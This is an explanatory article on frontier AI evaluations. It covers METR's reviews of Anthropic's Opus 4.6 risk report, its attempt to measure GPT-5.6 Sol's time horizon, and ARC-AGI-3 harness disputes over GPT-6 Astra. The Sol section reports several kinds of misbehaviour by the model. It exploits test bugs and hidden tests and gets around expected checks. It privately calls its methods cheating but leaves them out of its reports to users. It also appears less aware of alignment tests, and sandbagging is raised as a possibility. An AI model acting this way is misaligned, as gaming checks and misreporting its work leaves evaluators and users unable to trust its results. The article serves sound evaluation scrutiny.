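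Finer-grained survey answers might still be wrong. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It doubted even more that respondents could estimate the best performance anyone might get from a model they had not used much. METR graded this problem as significant too, because the survey was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rule-out.

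The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers would help rule in or out ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards at issue. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate the model's abilities, but it rated the issue minor and did not object to telling them what the survey was for.

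A more basic objection is that the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter commentary on the release, thezvi reacted with "Yikes" to Anthropic's decision to go ahead based on an employee survey. In a later instalment, thezvi called the release correct but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for a stronger model. However, an outsider could hardly have answered the survey question, because few people outside Anthropic know what its junior researchers' work involves.

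### Speeding up research without replacing researchers

Anthropic's choice of question had some merit. The risk report addressed models that could automate research across whole fields, which is much harder than doing one junior employee's job. A reliable finding that Opus 4.6 could not do the junior job would therefore have shown that it was well short of automating whole fields.

METR objected that AI might greatly speed up progress without fully automating anything. In its example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction of the research. METR rated the omission as significant.

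A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time and AI does the rest *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If choosing the direction of research takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI does everything else almost instantly, research runs about five times as fast, though every researcher still has a job. The real gain would be smaller because experiments also need computing time, which faster workers do not provide. But survey respondents could truthfully answer that the model was unable to replace anyone, and the survey could still miss a speedup of this size.

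Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, quoted in the same risk report, cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But Anthropic's argument dealt almost entirely with full automation. A table included some evidence about acceleration, giving the survey respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity and Anthropic's low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

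METR also found a gap in how Anthropic's risk report generalized from AI research to other fields. The report covered research in any domain, including energy, robotics and cyberwarfare, but Anthropic tested only AI research, assuming this would give early warning for the rest. METR thought the assumption was probably right but rated the lack of an explicit argument for it as significant. Anthropic could, for example, have compared how well models do against human experts in each field. METR did not look into the question deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

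### METR's verdict

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second. It also concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. If it had relied on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

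METR was persuaded largely by evidence from elsewhere. It had its own measurements of the model, including its time horizon. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months by then, and METR knew of no credible report of it substantially automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had privately shared more material, including examples of the model's mistakes and further analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

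METR called none of its objections "critical", but it explained that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply it. The grades therefore describe how much each flaw mattered once other evidence had shown the survey's conclusion to be right, and readers can infer little from them about how good the survey was as a test.

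The public's experience with the model is good but limited evidence that it could not easily replace junior researchers. A model that could would probably have attracted notice by May, when METR published its review and the three months covered by the survey's forecast had roughly passed. But this evidence came from releasing the model, so Anthropic could not have used it in February to decide whether to release it. The lack of reports is also weaker evidence about laboratories, which may not announce how far they have automated their own research.

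### Two versions of the review, and a veto

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot risk report the previous summer and edited it after comments from METR and an internal team. METR thought the pilot came much closer to the rigorous outside scrutiny it wanted, but it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It warned that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

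In its March 2026 assessment of the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but again found parts of the argument weak. It was mainly concerned that the model might recognise a test and behave better during it, so that Anthropic's tests would miss some bad behaviour. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

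The official review of the automated-research section began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for faster progress, the survey's questions, and details of the follow-ups. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

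On 27 April METR delivered two versions of its review. In the original, METR assessed the risk report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assessed the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it, and therefore dropped two objections, about the miscounted answer and the missing word "modest". The rating for the presentation of evidence also improved from a significant issue to "sufficient". The other objections and the verdict are the same in both versions. When METR (2026) published them on 8 May, it advised readers to use the original.

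A mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication, mainly so that the company could redact sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Because the two were still trying out the process, Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, at any time, that it was reviewing the report. This would have made a veto hard to use quietly, because people would have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic let METR publish its judgment that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. That is to Anthropic's credit, though METR had also endorsed the company's conclusion. Allowing publication would be harder for a company if a reviewer found the risk to be *higher* than the company claimed.

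METR also had limited access. It relied on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide, and did not get access more like an employee's until later.

### The correction and the test that replaced the survey

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public risk report in line with the updated review, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a corrected version. If it never did, Anthropic gets credit in the updated review for a correction that readers cannot see, and only the original review describes the published report.

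The estimate for Opus 4.6 stayed at "very low" throughout, and METR had given no reason to raise it. By late April, Anthropic also had a newer and much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR pointed out that neither the risk report's claim nor METR's own review applied to it.

In later assessments, Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company could meet that threshold without replacing any researchers, so the new test answers METR's objection about acceleration, whether or not METR prompted the change. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He worried more about the habit of rewriting thresholds. He expects laboratories to change or otherwise get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he argues that they should honour it even then.

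In August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its research was moving significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The clearest evaluations were again saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also mentions signs of acceleration.

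These findings seem inconsistent with the February survey, in which the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%, with individual estimates from 30% to 700%. Months later, with stronger models in use, the overall pace of research had still not doubled. Staff may have overestimated how much the model helped them, as METR's scepticism about self-reports would suggest. Or they may have been right about their own work, but delays elsewhere, such as waiting for computing power, limited the overall gain.

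Code output can similarly overstate how much research has sped up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that a typical Anthropic engineer in the second quarter of 2026 produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI models generated 80% of the company's code. Even if eight times the code meant coding eight times as fast, the same formula as before gives a research speedup of only about 1.5 times, assuming coding takes up 40% of research time and nothing else speeds up. Coding would have to take up about 57% of the time for the overall pace to double. The figures for code and for research can therefore both be right.

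Other measures give conflicting estimates of how quickly models are improving. The August report describes Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release. thezvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a broader index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills.

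The risk rating for automated research seems to have gone up between the February and August reports. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reads the August report from a cybersecurity angle, says the rating "stays" at "low" with noticeably less conviction. But the February report's summary table rated this risk "very low", though the confusion is understandable because the report's text also called it "low" in places.

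No outside body appears to have reviewed the August report before it came out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review, but thezvi and The Next Web both report that it had not done so. According to the news pages of the broker Webull, Anthropic's updated policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports.

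## GPT-5.6 Sol: a time horizon of 11, 71 or over 270 hours

METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because of METR's own measurements, including the model's time horizon. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The model cheated so often that the estimate was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not trust any of these figures, but it still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before it was published.

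### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. The version METR used for Sol is based on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

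METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. They have about five years' experience but do not know the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone already familiar with the code. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

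METR then runs the model several times on each task, scores every run as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits h and b separately to each model's results. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16.

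METR gets its 95% confidence interval by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of its tasks and runs. The interval shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had used a different set of similar tasks.

### Three ways to score a cheated run

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol found ways to learn about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before changing a score. METR detected cheating at a higher rate for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

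| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The ranking of the leading models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

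METR's standard rule keeps Sol comparable with earlier models. It also fits the meaning of a time horizon, because METR timed people who did the tasks properly, and only a proper solution can be compared with their times. A customer who needs a working program also has no use for one that only passes a faulty test. But the rule makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved the tasks without its shortcuts, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake when evaluators want to rule out a capability. The rule can also make the horizon too high, because METR counts any cheating it misses as a success.

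Discarding the cheated runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as it did on its other runs at similar tasks. If models cheat more when they are stuck, as seems likely, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimated horizon is too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

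The argument for counting cheating as success is that finding a flaw in a test takes skill, and an attacker would not care whether the model had followed the rules. But the difficulty of finding the flaw has little to do with how long the task takes a person. A model might cheat on a badly protected task in minutes and get credit for the 20 hours a person would need.

The standard rule is the easiest of the three to defend for comparing models, but it gives the least cautious answer for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

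Fixing the tasks and rerunning them would be better than any of these rules. When METR (2026) released the current set in January, it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also believes that task wording and harness prompts affect how often a model cheats. Results from the UK AI Security Institute support this. In its hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of attempts, compared with 15% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. METR's own tasks and harness may therefore partly explain how often Sol cheated in METR's tests.

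### How seven runs can add 47 hours

An invented example shows how cheating on a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in eight, fails honestly in five and cheats in the other seven. Suppose also that b is 0.6. Rearranging METR's formula gives the horizon:

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(P / (1 − P)) / b

If the evaluator counts the cheated runs as failures, the success rate is 8 out of 20 (40%) and the horizon is about 10 hours. Discarding them gives a rate of 8 out of 13 (62%) and a horizon of about 28 hours. Counting them as successes gives 15 out of 20 (75%) and about 57 hours. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, and it never attempted a task longer than 16 hours.

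METR's actual calculation is more sensitive than this, because the scoring also changes b. If a model appears to do nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones, the curve is flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. In the invented example, a success rate of 75% with b at 0.3 instead of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 200 hours.

This matters more because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, which gives about 30 runs at six per task. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the horizons of 71 and 270 hours come from extending the curve far beyond the data. METR has warned since May that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

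METR knew of problems with the method before it tested Sol. In a March analysis of Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of research tasks. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, although better results should not lower a measure of ability. The better results on easy tasks had made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

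The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates on any such list are likely to be too high, and METR's rough correction for this would lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and finds that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. It is therefore unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

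*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also criticises the logarithmic scale. It reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds fairly well outside that range, which is mildly reassuring about estimates for strong models.

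ErnestScribbler found that the rate of progress was much more robust than the horizons of individual models. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore more reliable for the overall trend than for any one model, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs a reliable estimate for that model.

Still, the treatment of cheating probably affected Sol's time horizon far more than these other choices would. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, while different ways of treating cheating changed Sol's by a factor of at least 24.

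### A verdict without a measurement

Ruling out a capability requires an upper limit on what the model can do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can find this limit only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. Even under the standard rule, the interval for Sol went up to 40 hours, longer than any task in the set. The time horizon therefore gave METR a reasonable lower limit on what Sol could do, but not a reasonable upper limit.

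METR relied on two other kinds of evidence: benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

A rough calculation from the trend makes the highest figure implausible. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three months, using only models since 2024, to about four months in more recent accounts. A real horizon of 270 hours would therefore have meant 13 to 18 months of normal progress in the four months since METR measured Opus 4.6. But the trend cannot rule out a sudden jump, and finding such jumps is one of the main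 reasons for testing each new model.

METR's other evidence is therefore important, and much of it came from OpenAI. In the research tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at finding bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, but still solved only some of the hard ones. When asked to improve small language models through further training, it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. Outside testers also measured its hacking ability. The security company Irregular judged Sol level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while the UK AI Security Institute found that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for GPT-5.5. Hacking is not AI research, but a model that had jumped more than a year ahead would probably have stood out more clearly. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the system card as describing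 a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 that was still short of Mythos.

A model might also score low on purpose. When Apollo Research gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, Sol's accuracy did not drop. But Apollo also found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in only 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have written less about them. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. Transformer was less reassured, because a model that cheats and hides its awareness of a test would be hard to catch.

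Even a true horizon of 270 hours would not by itself have put Sol at Critical. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon is not a running time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks. METR does not say in its post how many hours would correspond to the Critical threshold, but the threshold is so high that METR could be fairly confident Sol was below it.

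The same reasoning gives less support to OpenAI's own rating of Sol as below the lower threshold, High. METR's verdict covered only Critical. OpenAI had just replaced some of its older self-improvement tests because they were saturated or contained problems that no model could have solved. The system card's text gives a pass mark for every biology test but none for the new self-improvement tests, so the rating depended on OpenAI's judgment of the results as a whole. Anthropic had been in a similar position with its staff survey.

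### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check for confidential information and not judge its conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

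This matters because METR used information from OpenAI to reach its verdict. If the private benchmark scores had shown a dangerous jump in ability, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them. Readers would have had little way to tell a blocked report from an evaluation that METR had been too busy to finish, since METR says it skips some models. A reassuring evaluation is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an alarming one, even if the company has behaved well.

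Readers also have reasons to trust the post. In it, METR reported a record rate of cheating and said it had no robust measurement of the model, neither of which was good publicity for OpenAI. METR also acknowledged the limits of the arrangement, writing that nobody should take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability". The evaluation is better understood as the informed opinion of an outside organization that saw only part of the relevant evidence.

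OpenAI had required similar approval for METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, where METR noted that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval. The notice appeared again in METR's report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic had a comparable veto over the Opus 4.6 review. METR obtained better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Under those terms, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

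### Reporting the range

METR normally publishes a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. For Sol, it published three estimates that it did not consider reliable and explained why they differed. Readers learned more from this than they would have if METR had published nothing, or only the 11.3 hours given by its standard rule, without explanation.

Each figure comes from a different way of treating the cheated runs, so the span from 11 to 270 hours is not a confidence interval and the middle figure is not a best guess. A range is most useful for a decision when every value in it would lead to the same action. METR did not claim this for Sol, but argued from other evidence that the highest figure was wrong. That approach is reasonable, but it makes the decision only as reliable as that evidence.

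OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, gives none of the three figures. It says that METR found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the horizon robust, and it links to METR's post. It does not mention OpenAI's right of approval. Someone who read only the card would not know that the choice of scoring rule had changed the result by a factor of more than 20. OpenAI could argue that repeating numbers METR had said were not robust would only mislead people.

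OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Better instruction-following is an odd explanation for strategies that the instructions ruled out. Persistence is a plausible cause, since Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did in OpenAI's own coding tests, but it may not explain everything. When the UK AI Security Institute asked for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get around the checks it expected. It often described its methods as cheating in its private reasoning, then played them down or left them out of its report to the user.

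The failed measurement does not seem to have affected the release. OpenAI had already rated Sol below High for self-improvement in the preview version of the card, and it kept that rating when it released the model broadly in July.

### Longer tasks, and people to mark them

METR had been trying to replace its tasks for months. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the current set "nearly saturated" and wrote that stronger models would need longer tasks. In November, METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

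Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

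Longer tasks should let METR measure strong models without extending the curve so far. Having people mark the work also removes one opportunity for cheating, because there is no automatic scorer to exploit, but it makes the result depend on the markers' judgment. A company that disliked a low score on the test-design task could say that METR's staff had marked too harshly, and METR would have no automatic pass or fail result to cite in response.

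## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same set of games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The scores differed because of how much the model could remember, whereas METR's figures for Sol had differed because that model cheated. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI called either score wrong, but OpenAI put the higher one in a table next to other models' scores from the less helpful harness.

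### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a model can rely on its training data.

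ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It released 25 games as a public demonstration and withheld 110. Half of those form the "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, so called because the games have to pass through the companies' systems.

A model earns credit for finishing a level in few moves:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

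The human figure is the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If that is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. At 50 moves it gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human figure, but not enough to make up for levels it never finishes. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. Only moves count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

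Astra could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human median, so the score isn't the share of games it solved. It would get a similar score, 66.7%, by playing the first four levels of five-level games perfectly but never finishing the fifth. The second pattern is probably closer to what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once the strongest models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

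### What the harness threw away

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best model scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only 7.8%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had helped with unsolved problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Five days later, OpenAI published its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

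The company blamed ARC Prize's harness software, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. On the next turn, Sol's input included its past moves and brief notes on them but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarizes older material when the record grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

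The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. However, Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games and Sol on the public ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so part of its apparent lead may have come from easier games.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the test, accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. He still ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he allowed general settings open to every customer. He said that letting each company use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but he would accept that if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's models through an older interface without features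 that Anthropic's already had. If it had, the scores of Opus 5 and Sol were never directly comparable.

In September ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own methods of managing memory, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

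| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

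With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard harness it scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as with low effort, possibly because it then did more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which that harness kept. At low effort, it may have reasoned privately and lost that reasoning after every move. ARC Prize does not explain the result, but this explanation would fit OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong with Sol.

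### Comparing models, or buying one

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is a fairer way to compare models from different companies because they all work under the same conditions. It also thinks a truly general intelligence should need only a plain interface. Astra's results partly support this view. It invented a compact shorthand for noting where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next, and it scored eight times as high as Sol.

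But identical conditions do not affect all models equally, because a harness that discards private reasoning hurts a model more if it has learned to rely on that reasoning. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but separate from working out an unfamiliar game.

The Provider Adapter score is a better guide for customers because OpenAI offers both settings to any developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* confirms that the company documents them. The settings also made the test cheaper, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter on runs where it solved a game with both harnesses. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

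The higher figure would also matter more in a test of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can switch on the same settings.

The case for limiting harnesses is that some of them give the model part of the solution. In the spring, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. Its developers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. OpenAI's two settings contain no such strategy, so Chollet could accept them and still reject other harnesses.

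ARC Prize wrote in its April paper that official leaderboard scores would not use a harness, but its current testing policy allows both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, with separate, labelled results. ARC Prize had expected a change like this, predicting in the same paper that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own systems. The policy still limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, though all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that.

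### "Saturates"

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This is fair for the Provider Adapter results, where every setting scored above 96%, leaving almost no room for a better model to score higher, but it is not true of the Standard harness, where Astra still missed more than a third of the marks.

The results table in the post lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but not that the other two scores came from the official harness. It knew how much difference this made, because it had tripled Sol's score with the same two settings five weeks earlier. Many outlets repeated the comparison, including The Next Web, which later corrected itself and pointed out that the like-for-like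 figures were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI could have reported that improvement, which is still very large, without a footnote.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in a quotation for OpenAI's post that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. On the same day, the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It argued that games with fixed rules and definite goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, said there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI yet.

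Kamradt based "human parity" on the number of moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels, but that median leaves out people who never finished the level. OpenAI had estimated in July that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games. By that measure, Astra may have been ahead of most people even with the Standard harness, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

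*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that other figures had changed too. Astra's score on an internal test of how often it makes things up (lower is better) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then acknowledged that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The post has since gone back to 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol.

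The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which was also ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort, which may explain why the figure later changed. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the best of six runs will tend to overstate a model's performance slightly.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because settings often change in the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They said a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and keep the results that suit its marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation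 omitted the number of questions in the internal test. Some of the edits helped Anthropic's models, which is evidence against a deliberate campaign to favor OpenAI's own. But OpenAI published no list of changes, and readers could find them only in archived copies. Chen suggested that companies report what has changed whenever they revise a score.

### The earlier dispute over o3

OpenAI had been through a similar argument about Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it, and it scored about 10%.

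Several things could explain the gap without anyone having lied. OpenAI had tested an early version of o3 with a lot of computing power, then tuned the released version for chat and other products. OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness. Epoch ran the model on a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. Because several things changed at once, nobody could say how much each had contributed. ARC Prize's table for Astra is much more informative, because the model and the games stay the same and only the harness and the effort vary.

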